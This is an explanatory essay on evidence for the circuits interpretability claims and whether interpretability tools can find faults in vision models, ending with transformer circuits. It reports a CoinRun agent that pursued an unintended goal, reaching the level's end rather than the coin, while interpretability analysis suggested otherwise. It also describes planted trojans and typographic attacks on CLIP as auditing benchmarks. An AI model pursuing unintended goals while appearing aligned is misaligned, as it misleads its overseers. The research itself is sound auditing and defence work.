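Most of the evidence for the three claims in *Zoom In* came from the group that made them, and most of it concerned one network. Other researchers have tested parts of each claim, in some cases before the article came out.

### Are neurons easier to interpret than other directions?

*Zoom In* allows a feature to be any direction in a layer, but the circuits group mostly studied single neurons. Starting with neurons makes sense only if they are easier to interpret than other directions. A 2013 paper co-written by Christian Szegedy found that they were no easier to interpret than random combinations of neurons.

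Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, tested this by comparing neurons with labels, so that nobody had to judge what a picture looked like. They used images with labels for about 1,200 concepts, including objects, parts of objects, textures and colours, in most cases pixel by pixel. For each neuron, they marked the regions where its activation was in its top 0.5%, then scored how well those regions matched each concept:

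score = (pixels in both the marked regions and the concept) / (pixels in either)

If a neuron marks 100 pixels, the label "dog" covers 400, and 50 pixels are in both, the score is 50/450, or 0.11. Bau and colleagues counted a neuron as a detector if it scored above 0.04. This threshold is stricter than it sounds, because each neuron marks so little of the images. If dogs cover 5% of all pixels, a neuron that marks 0.5% of all pixels, all of them on dogs, scores only 0.1. Other thresholds changed the detector counts but not the ranking of networks.

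They then rotated the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an older classifier, which they had trained to recognize scenes. Here is what a rotation does to two neurons, one for dogs and one for cars:

r<sub>1</sub> = (dog + car) / √2

r<sub>2</sub> = (dog − car) / √2

A dog alone now gives 0.71 for both r<sub>1</sub> and r<sub>2</sub>, and a car alone gives 0.71 for r<sub>1</sub> and −0.71 for r<sub>2</sub>, so r<sub>1</sub> responds to both. No information is lost, since the next layer could recover the dog neuron's value by computing (r<sub>1</sub> + r<sub>2</sub>) / √2.

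After a random rotation of all 256 neurons, the layer had detectors for 80% fewer concepts. Smaller rotations did less damage. If the original neurons had been no better than random directions, the number of concepts should have stayed about the same. Training had therefore aligned many concepts with individual neurons, even though the network could have classified scenes equally well without that alignment. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), an extended version of the work, reached the same conclusion.

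The automatic labels were imperfect. In a separate check on the unrotated network, raters judged labels for neurons whose meaning people could agree on. In the last convolutional layer, they accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of labels written by people. In the first layer, they accepted only 37% of the automatic labels. The method also misses any feature that has no label in the dataset, so a high-low frequency detector would probably score badly even though it has a simple explanation.

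How closely features align with neurons also depends on the training method. Batch normalization, a common technique that rescales activations during training, greatly reduced the number of detectors in AlexNet, while accuracy rose slightly from 50.0% to 50.5%. Bau and colleagues suspected that the technique lets the network rotate its features as it trains.

### Does the network need its selective neurons?

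A neuron could be easy to interpret without being important. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, compared how strongly each neuron favoured one class with how much the network suffered when they removed it. They measured the preference like this:

selectivity = (μ<sub>max</sub> − μ<sub>rest</sub>) / (μ<sub>max</sub> + μ<sub>rest</sub>)

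Here μ<sub>max</sub> is the neuron's highest average activation for any class, and μ<sub>rest</sub> is its average for all the other classes. A neuron that averages 3 for dumbbells and 1 for everything else scores 0.5.

Morcos and colleagues removed neurons by fixing their outputs at zero. In a small network that reads handwritten digits, a neuron's selectivity had almost no correlation with the damage from removing it (0.095). In a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, the correlation was −0.428, so removing the more selective neurons tended to do less harm. In a 50-layer ImageNet network, removing highly selective neurons did no more harm than removing others. They warned that studying selective neurons, or finding the input that most activates a single neuron, might be misleading.

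This objection to the circuits work is weaker than it looks, because curves appear on clocks, cups and many other things, so a neuron can be very selective for curves without favouring any class. Morcos and colleagues acknowledged that they had measured selectivity for classes, not features. Most of the negative correlation in the CIFAR-10 network came from its early layers, where you would expect edge and curve detectors that many later neurons depend on.

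Removing one neuron is also a poor test if others carry the same information. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) describes a later study that removed many neurons together and found that class selectivity was mildly beneficial. Leavitt and Morcos also tried to get around the problem themselves by penalizing class selectivity during training, so that the network could adapt to having less of it. Performance barely suffered and sometimes improved.

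A network therefore doesn't need neurons devoted to single classes. It may still need neurons for curves or fur, but you can't assume a neuron is important just because it is easy to interpret.

### More curve detectors than anyone had counted

If some features are spread over several neurons, a survey of individual neurons will miss them. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, used sparse autoencoders to search for such features in the five early layers that the circuits group had surveyed. Gorton repeated the group's test with drawn curves of many orientations and radii. Some of the features closely matched the known curve neurons, and others responded to orientations between those that the known neurons detect.

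Neuron 359 in mixed3b responds to curves in two very different orientations. The autoencoder mostly explained it with three features, one for each curve and one for both. Gorton suspected the double feature was a mistake by the autoencoder. When Gorton trained two more autoencoders with a stronger penalty on using many features at once, the double feature weakened and the two single-curve features grew. This supports Gorton's suspicion, but it also shows that which features an autoencoder finds depends partly on a setting the researcher chooses.

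The circuits group had been unable to categorize neuron 44 in the second layer, conv2d1. The autoencoder separated it into features for brightness gradients at various angles, colour contrast and complex edge patterns. It also split neuron 376 in mixed3b, which detects boundaries but responds more strongly to those with fur on one side, into a general boundary detector and one for fur.

Gorton checked each feature on images sampled at ten levels of activation, not just on the images that activated it most strongly. But the paper, which Gorton calls a very early report, is a collection of examples. Gorton thinks they are representative but doesn't try to show this systematically.

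The original experiment also covered only one branch of mixed3b. Gorton later trained an autoencoder on all its branches and found that many features were spread across them. Even the most concentrated feature had only about 80% of its positive weight in the 5 × 5 branch. The features most concentrated there tended to be curve detectors, which may be partly why the circuits group found so many of them by looking at neurons. In 2025, Bozoukov reported examples of superposition across layers.

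Gorton found that the PyTorch copy of InceptionV1 in Lucent differed slightly from the original in a normalization step, which changed the network's behaviour significantly. Gorton corrected the copy, but anyone who had used the uncorrected version was studying a somewhat different network.

### Could a circuit turn out to be wrong?

Seven months after *Zoom In*, Leavitt and Morcos argued that interpretability researchers relied too heavily on intuition. A striking picture can make people feel that they understand a network, whether or not the picture is accurate. Researchers who inspect pictures by eye can also unintentionally choose the ones that fit their theory.

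They listed *Zoom In* among the works that base claims only on visualization or other qualitative evidence. This is unfair to the work on curve detectors, since the circuits group had measured the detectors' responses to drawn curves and labelled hundreds of images without seeing the activations. The description is fairer for the car circuit, for which the published evidence is mostly pictures and weights.

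Leavitt and Morcos also objected that many hypotheses in the field were too weak. For example, finding feature-selective neurons is weak evidence that they are important, because they might exist without affecting the network's answers. A stronger hypothesis would predict that removing a curve neuron should lower accuracy on images of round objects, and that the loss should be larger for neurons more selective for curves. Leavitt and Morcos also proposed removing a curve direction spread over several neurons. If this lowers accuracy more than removing individual curve neurons does, the network relies more on the distributed feature.

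The seven lines of evidence for curve detectors establish what the neurons detect, how they detect it, and that later neurons use their output. They don't establish how much the network's final answers depend on these neurons. Gorton's results make this more worthwhile to test, because there are now specific curve directions to remove.

Olah and colleagues had already answered part of the criticism with their argument about predicting the effect of edited weights. For a small enough circuit, they said, this effect can be worked out mathematically. They accepted that such claims are much narrower than claims about the whole network, but hoped that researchers could eventually build up from circuits to whole networks.

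This is a good answer in principle, but a claim that can be tested may not have been tested. The hand-written curve detectors are the best example of a circuit that was. Removing the neuron for right-facing heads and necks was a less demanding test. *Zoom In* said that a future article would test the dog-head circuit by editing its weights, but none of the nine articles in the thread was about that circuit.

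*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) gives a similar assessment of the wider field. It rates causal and mechanistic research as closer to Leavitt and Morcos's standard than other interpretability research, with weakly to moderately falsifiable hypotheses. It argues that a claim that could guide debugging needs a stable unit to intervene on, predictable effects and clear criteria for success or failure. Gorton's work suggests that a stable unit may be hard to find, since the best unit may be a direction that changes with the autoencoder's settings.

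The charge of hand-picking is weaker for the early layers, where the group tried to categorize every neuron, than for the later ones. But categorizing a neuron is much easier than explaining its weights, and the curve circuit contains less than 1% of the network's weights. In 2025, eleven years after InceptionV1's publication, Bozoukov wrote that there was still work to do to understand it "on a zoomed out scale".

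### The same features in other networks

*Zoom In* offered only anecdotal evidence for universality, but it described what stronger evidence would require. Researchers would have to characterize several features carefully, show that the same ones form in many networks, and show that similar weights connect them. Finding neurons in two networks that tend to be active on the same images isn't enough, because the neurons may detect different features. A fur detector and a detector for dogs' bodies, for example, would often be active together.

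Network Dissection gives some broader evidence, though it also falls short of this standard. Bau and colleagues retrained AlexNet from three random starting points and got similar numbers of detectors each time, but this doesn't show that the detectors were the same.

Comparing networks trained on different tasks gives evidence against the strongest form of universality. Networks that learned without human labels, for example by solving puzzles made from images, had many texture detectors but relatively few object detectors. A network trained to add colour to greyscale photographs had almost no colour detectors. This is unsurprising, since it never received colour as an input, but it shows that the features a network learns depend on its task and data.

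There is less evidence about circuits. Hubinger wrote in 2019 that Olah's team had found separate pathways for left-facing and right-facing dogs in many different models. Four months later, *Zoom In* showed only curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors across several networks. A careful comparison of the dog pathways would have been much better evidence for universality, since dog heads are far more specific than curves.

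### High-low frequency detectors in mice

Biologists had found curve detectors in animals before anyone found them in InceptionV1, so that match was no surprise. *Zoom In* suggested a harder test: finding a feature in an artificial network first and then discovering it in a brain. Some neuroscientists had told the circuits group that high-low frequency detectors might be a candidate.

*Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (Ding, Tran and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar finding in mice. The researchers recorded many neurons in the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to process visual input, and trained models to predict their responses. They used the models to create varied images that should excite a particular neuron, then checked the predictions in live mice. This method is close to feature visualization with a diversity term, except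 that the target is a living cell.

The images showed that some neurons respond differently to two parts of their field of view. In one part they respond best to a fine texture, which can shift without reducing the response much, and in the other to a coarse pattern in a fixed position. Andreas Tolias, one of the researchers, said in a University of Göttingen statement that the classic cells of the visual cortex respond to edges in brightness, whereas these neurons respond to differences in texture or spatial frequency, which help separate an object from its background. The circuits group had proposed almost the same use for the detectors in InceptionV1.

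The match isn't exact, because the blur detectors that feed InceptionV1's neurons respond mostly regardless of orientation, while the coarse side of the mouse neurons responds best to a particular pattern. The discovery also wasn't fully independent, since *Zoom In* thanks Sophia Sanborn, who later co-wrote the mouse paper, for discussing connections between circuits and neuroscience. But the mouse team generated the images from recorded responses, so knowing about the artificial detectors would have made the pattern easier to recognize but would not have created it.

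This is the best evidence so far for universality. Olah and colleagues had said in advance that a successful prediction of this kind would be "extremely strong evidence" for it. That seems right for this feature but too strong for universality as a whole. Any system that has to find objects in natural scenes might benefit from comparing detail with blur, so brains and artificial networks could share this feature without sharing more specialized ones or computing features in the same way.

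### Do better networks become easier to interpret?

Interpretability of this kind would be of limited use for AI safety if it stopped working on more capable systems. Olah's forecast, as Hubinger described it in 2019, has four stages:

1. Very simple models are easy to interpret. In linear regression, for example, each input has one coefficient.
2. Somewhat larger models are confusing, because they don't have the capacity to represent the concepts they need and rely on muddled versions.
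3. As models improve towards human level, their concepts become clearer. Olah's example was that InceptionV1 is easier to interpret than AlexNet.
4. Beyond human level, the concepts stay clear but become increasingly alien to people.

Hubinger thought the decline in the last stage might come from relying on an unaided human, and that a person with enough AI help might avoid it.

The 2017 results fit the third stage. Bau and colleagues found the most concepts in ResNet, followed by VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. But part of this ranking could come from the number of neurons. When they tripled the width of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, they found many more detectors even though accuracy fell by half a percentage point. Morcos and colleagues raised the same objection to drawing strong conclusions from counts.

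Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) ran a more direct test in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*. They gave more than 1,900 people the task from the first human experiment on feature visualization, using reference images to pick the photograph that activates a neuron more. They compared nine networks, from GoogLeNet with 6.8 million weights to ConvNeXt-B with 89 million, and training sets from about 1 million to 400 million images. They chose 84 units at random from each network.

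With photographs as references, people were right about 80% of the time for every network, and most of the differences between networks weren't statistically significant. People did worse on the newest designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, than on GoogLeNet. With optimized images, people tended to do worse on networks that classified more accurately. Networks whose decisions resembled human ones were no easier to interpret.

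The 80% accuracy was also close to a best case. For two versions of ResNet-50, the researchers replaced the most extreme test photographs with ones around the 99th percentile of the neuron's activations. Accuracy dropped sharply, and with optimized images it was close to chance. People had learned to recognize what activates a neuron most, but not much about how it responds to other images.

Olah could reply that single neurons are the wrong things to count. His forecast was about concepts, and Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that testing single neurons is an assumption of their approach. A larger network might have clearer features that are spread over more neurons. This is a serious reply, given what Gorton found. But Zimmermann and colleagues had expected larger models to need less superposition, and they found no sign that individual neurons in those models were easier to interpret.

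The forecast can fit almost any result unless someone says beforehand where human level is, because a rise in interpretability can be counted as the third stage and a fall as the fourth. One could also argue, for instance, that the newest networks have passed human level at classifying photographs and entered the fourth stage. The forecast's one partial success was in two networks trained on much larger collections of images with captions, where later layers were easier to interpret than early ones. This pattern was much weaker in the same designs trained on ImageNet.

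### Where each claim stands

The claim about features has held up best, as long as a feature can be a direction and not just a neuron. Researchers have found too many understandable features, with too many different methods, for them all to be illusions. No one has proven that features are the fundamental units of a network, and people's descriptions of features are much more reliable for strong activations than for weak ones.

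The claim that people can rigorously understand circuits is true of the curve circuit and at least plausible for several others in early vision. Nobody has shown that it holds for a whole network, even one as small as InceptionV1.

Universality is probably true of some simple visual features and remains open for complex features and most circuits. Olah's forecast has held up worst, because the best available test found no improvement with scale for single neurons in vision models. The forecast now depends on whether features spread over many neurons behave differently.

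## Could these tools find faults in a whole model?

The curve detectors took months to understand, and an auditor can't spend months on every family of neurons in case one is faulty. Auditors need tools that survey a whole model and point to its faults. Olah and his collaborators built several between 2018 and 2021. OpenAI's *Introducing activation atlases* (2019) described the purpose as identifying weaknesses and investigating failures as people used AI in increasingly sensitive settings. Finding a real fault is evidence that a tool can do this, and the evidence is much stronger if a test set or a simple search would have missed the fault.

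### Tracing an answer back to neurons

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* estimates how much a neuron contributed to a class score by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the score:

contribution of neuron k to class c = a<sub>k</sub> · ∂z<sub>c</sub> / ∂a<sub>k</sub>

If a floppy-ear detector outputs 3, and a small rise in its output raises the "Labrador retriever" score by half as much (a gradient of 0.5), its contribution is 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. This calculation works well for neurons in the layer just before the class scores, because each score is a weighted sum of their outputs. For earlier layers it is only an approximation. Suppose the later layers add the outputs of an ear detector and a snout detector but cap the total at 1. If both detectors output 1, a small change to either doesn't affect the score, so both gradients and both contributions are 0, even though the score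 would be 0 without the two detectors.

Adding up the contributions at each position gives a heat map, often called a saliency map, of where the evidence was. Adding them up for each neuron shows what the evidence was. Each sum loses the information the other shows, and keeping the contributions separate by both position and neuron means looking at about 100,000 numbers for one photograph in layer mixed4c (196 positions times 512 neurons).

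The researchers reduced this with non-negative matrix factorization, which the circuits group later used on the high-low frequency detectors. They wrote the activations as a table with a row for each position and a column for each neuron, then approximated it as a product of two smaller tables:

A ≈ P · C

With six groups, P contains 196 × 6 numbers showing where each group is active, and C contains 6 × 512 showing which neurons belong to each group. That is 4,248 numbers instead of 100,352, and a person only has to look at six pictures. Factorizing the activations summarizes what the network detected, while factorizing the contributions summarizes what mattered for its answer. The groups fit only one photograph, so the program has to compute new ones for each photograph.

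The article acknowledged that attribution was its weak point. It said there was reason to believe that none of the existing attribution methods was quite right, but it treated attribution between neighbouring layers, where the relationship is close to linear, as trustworthy.

Later in 2018, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues published a test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and checked whether the heat maps changed. A map that explains what the network learned should change a lot as that learning is erased. The maps from two popular methods, guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, hardly changed when the higher layers were random. They mostly traced the outlines of objects, which an edge detector can do without any training. Plain gradients and a method called Grad-CAM passed the test.

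The formula above is closely related to Grad-CAM, so it would probably pass too. But passing only shows that a map depends on what the network learned, not that the map is right. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* also mostly used its tools to explain why the network chose a label, rather than to look for faults.

### Baseballs and sharks

Attribution explains one photograph at a time, so an auditor would still have to choose the right photograph. The activation atlas covers a whole layer at once. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* describes the steps:

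1. Run a million training images through InceptionV1 and record the activations of one layer at one random position in each image.
2. Use a program such as UMAP to place the million lists of activations on a flat map, with similar lists close together.
3. Lay a grid over the map and average the activations in each cell.
4. Make an image for each average by feature visualization, and label the cell with the class it most supports.

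The fourth step uses an unusual objective:

(h · v)<sup>n+1</sup> / (‖h‖ ‖v‖)<sup>n</sup>

Here v is the cell's average activation and h is the activation that the new image produces. The objective is the dot product of v and h, multiplied n times by the cosine of the angle between them. If v is (1, 0), the cell involves only the first of two neurons. An image that produces (4, 4) has a dot product of 4, and one that produces (3, 0) has a dot product of 3, so the dot product alone ranks the first image higher even though it also activates the wrong neuron. With n = 1, the scores become 2.8 and 3, and the second image, which matches v better, ranks higher.

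To look for faults, the researchers compared pairs of similar classes, plotting each activation by how much more it supported one class than the other. When they compared "snorkel" with "scuba diver", they found that a round, shiny, metallic feature supported "scuba diver" but supported "steam locomotive" even more. The network seemed to be using its locomotive detectors to recognize air tanks. When they compared "grey whale" with "great white shark", they found a detector that responded both to the red stitching on a baseball and to a shark's white teeth and pink mouth.

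Given these associations, adding a baseball to a picture of a whale should make the network more likely to label it a shark. When the researchers pasted a small baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale, the top label became "great white shark". With a larger baseball, it became "baseball". Noodles had a weaker effect, shifting the network's output from "frying pan" towards "wok", probably because more woks than frying pans in the training photographs contained noodles.

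The team then tested ten patches for each comparison on 1,000 training images. The patches changed the label to the predicted one in about 40% of images, or about 50% if the researchers could choose the best corner and size. They also tried patches of random noise to check that the pictures weren't working just by covering up the whale.

This is the best evidence in the early work that looking inside a network reveals what testing misses. An ordinary test set is very unlikely to contain a whale with a baseball, and the researchers got the idea from the atlas before they knew such patches existed. But they tested only one network, and not every comparison yielded a working patch. They acknowledged that a different approach would probably be better for finding patches systematically, and that adversarial patches, which a program optimizes directly to fool the network, are far more reliable.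 Someone might also have found the noodle problem by looking through the training photographs of woks.

An atlas shows only activations that occur in the sampled images, so it would miss a fault whose trigger appears in none of them. Atlases of two slightly different networks also aren't comparable, so researchers can't use them to track what changes during training.

### An agent that plays CoinRun

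Image classifiers don't act, whereas many worries about advanced AI concern systems that do. *Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) applied the same tools to an agent that plays a video game called CoinRun. The agent runs and jumps through a randomly generated level, avoiding buzzsaws, enemies and lava, and gets a reward only for collecting the coin at the end. A convolutional network takes a single 64 × 64 pixel frame as input and outputs a probability for each action and an estimate of how likely the agent is to succeed.

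To work out which objects affected that estimate, the researchers used integrated gradients, a method that averages the gradient while scaling all the activations up from 0 to their real values:

contribution = a ⊙ ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>1</sup> ∇F(αa) dα

F is the network's estimate as a function of the activations a, α is the scale, and ⊙ means multiplying each activation by its own average gradient. Averaging the gradients handles the capped score from earlier. The ear and snout total reaches the cap when both detectors are at half their full activation, so each gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second. Each detector gets 0.5 credit, and the credits add up to the score.

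Factorizing these contributions gave a handful of features for objects such as coins, buzzsaws and enemies. The agent fails about 1 level in 200, and the researchers could usually work out why. In one failure, a moving enemy briefly hid a buzzsaw, and the agent, which has no memory, jumped too far. In another, it pressed "down" to delay a jump and stepped off a box onto an enemy.

They also found frames in which the network "hallucinated" an object. A curved yellow-brown shape in the background raised the estimate from 95% to 98% because the network's coin feature responded to it. These errors lasted one frame and didn't affect play. They picked out these frames with an ordinary statistic that compares how an action turned out with what the network had estimated, then used the interpretability tools to explain the errors.

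The researchers also edited the network, by removing the direction for buzzsaws from the input to the next layer. If v is that direction, they multiplied the next layer's weights by:

P = I − vv<sup>T</sup> / ‖v‖²

This leaves everything at right angles to v unchanged. They did the same for enemies moving left, then ran each version on 10,000 levels.

| Agent | Failed on a buzzsaw | Failed on an enemy moving left | Failed on an enemy moving right |
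|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% |
| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% |
| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% |
| Original, with invisible buzzsaws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

This is close to the falsifiable prediction about behaviour that Leavitt and Morcos asked for that same year. The edits caused the expected failures and few others. The rise in the last column of the third row is probably because enemies can turn round. In the bottom row, making buzzsaws invisible did much more damage than removing the buzzsaw feature, so the network must have had other ways to detect them that the analysis missed.

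It also missed something more important. The interface showed coins as favorable for the agent, which fits the natural assumption that the agent was trying to reach them. In 2021, other researchers moved the coin from its usual position at the right-hand end of the level to random locations. The agents they trained, and the one Hilton and colleagues had published, mostly ran past the coin to the end of the level while competently dodging obstacles.

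This is the most important fault in this section for alignment, because the agent kept its skills but pursued a goal its trainers hadn't intended. The published analysis would have reassured an auditor who was worried about that. However, Hilton and colleagues weren't testing what the agent's goal was, and they had warned that attribution could mislead when two things always appear together, such as coins and the long walls at the end of levels. When later researchers applied the same tools to the changed levels, coins generally no longer raised the network's estimate, which rose much more as the agent neared the far wall. That comparison used a slightly different version of the game, which may have affected the result. The tools helped only after someone had thought of moving the coin, and that change was enough to expose the fault without them.

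### Does varied training make networks easier to read?

The CoinRun work also led Hilton and colleagues to propose the "diversity hypothesis", that interpretable features tend to form at a given level of abstraction if and only if the training data is varied enough at that level. They found clear features in only one of the network's five convolutional layers, the one that detects objects, and object layout is what CoinRun randomizes. A network trained on only a few game levels can memorize them without learning a general buzzsaw detector.

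They tested this by training agents on different numbers of levels. Two researchers then judged the features of each agent without being told the number. These are averages over two agents for each number of levels:

| Training levels | New levels completed | Features judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

The trend is strong, but the judgements were noisy. For one agent trained on 100 levels, one researcher called 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other called 8.75%. The researchers could also partly guess the number of levels from the graphs, and they stopped when they thought the trend was clear. Hilton and colleagues called the hypothesis "highly unproven".

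If the diversity hypothesis is right, it gives a better reason than size alone to expect some larger models to be easier to interpret, since developers usually train them on more varied data. It would also imply that interpretability works worst where the training data varied little, which is where a model is most likely to have learned the wrong thing. The coin's position, for example, never varied during training.

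Feature visualization failed on this agent beyond the first layer. It produced only featureless clouds of colour, and nothing the researchers tried made a noticeable difference, so they had to use patches from real frames instead.

### Apples labelled "iPod"

In January 2021, OpenAI released CLIP, a model trained to match images from the internet with their captions. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) found that many of its neurons respond to the same idea in several forms. One neuron responds to photographs of Spider-Man, drawings of him, and the written word "spider". They sampled 50 neurons from the last convolutional layer of the image side and judged 76% interpretable, 18% polysemantic and 6% uninterpretable.

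If a neuron responds to both a thing and its name, written text might fool the network. OpenAI's research summary, *Multimodal neurons*, reports that a "finance" neuron responds to both piggy banks and the string "$$$", and that writing "$$$" on a picture of a dog can make CLIP classify it as a piggy bank. The news site The Decoder reproduced OpenAI's best-known example, in which CLIP classified an apple as an iPod because of a handwritten note on it saying "iPod".

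The researchers measured this by printing a word at eight fixed places on each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They used a simple classifier trained on CLIP's neurons and counted a success when the classifier's top label changed to the intended one.

| Text added | Intended label | Success rate | How the researchers found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| trash | waste container | 95.4% | inspecting neurons |
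| shark | great white shark | 62.2% | searching class names |
| meow | Siamese cat | 46.5% | inspecting neurons |
| $$$ | piggy bank | 36.4% | inspecting neurons |

The most successful attacks reached a 97% success rate while changing about 7% of the pixels. These figures leave little doubt that the weakness is real, but inspecting neurons contributed less to the attacks than the usual account suggests. Goh and colleagues list nine attacks by how they found them. Three came from inspecting neurons and six from a brute-force search through short class names. According to the article's credits, Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, was the first to notice that it was learning to read, and he proposed the attacks once the team knew that it used text to classify images. Anyone who had noticed that CLIP could read could have tried an attack with pen and paper, without inspecting neurons. Inspecting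 neurons did turn up words that a search of class names would have missed, such as "meow".

Some people don't think labeling the apple "iPod" is a mistake. The classifier has to choose one label, and "iPod" is a reasonable caption for a picture in which that word is prominent. CLIP might represent both the apple and the note. This is a fair objection to the claim that the network can't tell an apple from an iPod, but the label would still mislead someone who relied on it to decide what was in the picture.

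Inspecting neurons seems to have been more useful for finding biased associations, because nobody had to choose a word to test first. OpenAI reported a "Middle East" neuron associated with terrorism, an "immigration" neuron that responds to Latin America, and a neuron that fires for both dark-skinned people and gorillas. The researchers checked one of these patterns without relying on any one neuron, by feeding CLIP images of written words. Among the words that didn't contain "terror", "Muslims" was closest to "Terrorist". Researchers had already documented similar biases in models of text, so a standard test for bias might have caught this too.

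An auditor who finds no neuron for something can't conclude that the model can't recognize it. In the same research, CLIP could often recognize that a photograph came from San Francisco, and sometimes identify the neighbourhood, but OpenAI's researchers couldn't find a San Francisco neuron or a sensible combination of neurons for it.

Written labels are still a problem for these models. Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark from photographs of real objects with real written labels, along with copies with the text removed or added digitally. *Towards Mechanistic Defenses Against Typographic Attacks in CLIP* (2025) uses knowledge of CLIP's internals to reduce the effect of written labels without retraining, and reports improvements of up to about 20% on one test. *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* (2025) used polysemantic neurons to generate attacks.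 If a neuron responds to both ships and cars, for example, adding certain unrelated content to an image can make the network confuse the two, and the method can produce such images in bulk.

### Faults planted on purpose

All these examples are limited as evidence because the researchers reported the faults they found, and nobody knows how many they missed. A fairer test is to plant known faults and see whether people can find them, which was also the idea behind Clarity's auditing game. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) ran this kind of test on a ResNet-50 classifier with 12 planted trojans, which are hidden associations between a trigger and a wrong label.

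| Kind of trojan | Example | How often the triggers worked |
|---|---|---|
| A small picture pasted into the image | smiley emoji → bullfrog | 92–98% |
| The whole image redrawn in some texture | elephant skin → ice cream | 82–100% |
| An object already in the photograph | fork → cicada | 31–43% |

Half of the eight trojans in the first two rows worked on only one class. For example, a green star made the network classify wallets as orangutans but was meant not to affect images of other things. The researchers planted each of the eight by altering only 1 training image in 3,000. Planting all 12 trojans lowered the network's accuracy on clean images by 2.9 percentage points, so an ordinary accuracy score would show a slightly worse network without revealing triggers such as forks.

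Casper and colleagues first tried 16 attribution methods. They gave the methods a large advantage by supplying images that already contained a pasted trigger, so each method only had to highlight it. Most still struggled to do better than a simple edge detector. The sanity checks had found much the same problem five years earlier, in a less practical form.

They then tested seven methods that create images from scratch and so don't need a photograph of the trigger. Four were versions of feature visualization. Two visualized the output for the target class, and two visualized the ten neurons for which doubling the activation most increased that output. The other three methods were ordinary adversarial patches, a method designed to recover trojans, and "robust feature-level adversaries", which search for a patch among the images that a generator network can make. The researchers measured how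 much each method's pictures helped people identify the trigger.

Robust feature-level adversaries did best on average, ahead of every version of feature visualization. Casper and colleagues concluded that methods of this type did more than attribution methods while using less information, but still had a lot of room for improvement. They developed two variants of the best method. One trains the generator to produce a range of patches, and the other searches for natural images to paste in, automating what the atlas researchers had done by hand with a baseball.

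A public competition in 2024 used the same benchmark. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* reports that the entries set a new record but that helping people diagnose trojans reliably was still difficult.

The benchmark was probably easier than a real audit in two ways. The methods started from the class that the trojan produced, while a real auditor wouldn't know which of 1,000 outputs to suspect. Trojans also tend to be unusually strong associations. But the tests used only images, and a skilled researcher who could also read weights might have done better.

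### Would simpler methods have found the same faults?

Most of the faults that people found with these tools could be found across a whole model once somebody knew what to look for. A program that pasted pictures of every class onto pictures of every other class would eventually combine baseballs and whales. A search through class names found most of the written-label attacks, and changing the game exposed the CoinRun agent's goal when the attribution hadn't.

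Knowing what to look for is often the hard part, though, and the tools helped with that. Carter and the other atlas researchers had no reason to suspect baseballs until they saw one next to a shark's mouth, and Goh and colleagues didn't need to suspect a particular bias before finding it. This helps an auditor who uses the tools to find things to test, but it falls well short of the pre-release audit that Olah described in 2019. Casper and colleagues wrote in 2023 that interpretability tools had identified comparatively few previously unknown bugs, and little in the vision work up to then contradicts them.

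## What carried over to language models?

In December 2021, researchers at Anthropic began the Transformer Circuits Thread, a second series of articles on circuits, led by Olah and this time about language models. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) described the Distill articles as an effort to reverse engineer InceptionV1 and said they wanted to do something similar for large language models. The new series also kept Distill's practice of printing comments and replications from outside researchers with some of its articles.

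This debt is therefore explicit, but Elhage and colleagues also warned that the circuits approach had to be "significantly rethought" because language models contain a component unlike anything in a convolutional network.

### Attention heads in place of fixed positions

That component is the attention head. Modern language models are transformers, which cut text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predict the next one. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream, and every layer adds to those numbers. Some layers, called MLP layers, contain ordinary neurons and work on each token separately. Attention heads copy information from one token to another.

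A convolutional filter also gathers information from other positions, but always from the same relative positions, such as one pixel to the left. An attention head chooses where to look. Leaving out biases and activation functions, the two operations are:

convolution: y(p) = Σ<sub>d</sub> W<sub>d</sub> · x(p + d)

attention: y(p) = Σ<sub>h</sub> Σ<sub>q</sub> A<sub>h</sub>(p, q) · W<sub>h</sub> · x(q)

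Here x(q) is the list of numbers at position q, and y(p) is the result at position p. W<sub>d</sub> holds the weights for one cell of the filter, and W<sub>h</sub> holds the weights of head h. A<sub>h</sub>(p, q) is the share of head h's attention at position p that goes to position q.

If a head always gives all its attention to the previous token, then A<sub>h</sub>(p, p − 1) is 1, every other share is 0, and the head contributes W<sub>h</sub> · x(p − 1), exactly as one cell of a filter would. You can rewrite any convolution as a set of heads like this, each with its own fixed offset. But a head could also attend to the most recent verb, whether it is two tokens back or twenty. Elhage and colleagues therefore treat attention as a generalization of convolution.

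Researchers can interpret the 25 weights between two curve detectors in an image classifier because the weights form a grid in which the curve is visible. Weights in a transformer have no such grid, but researchers can sort them by the attention head that carried the information, which gives them a similar structure to interpret.

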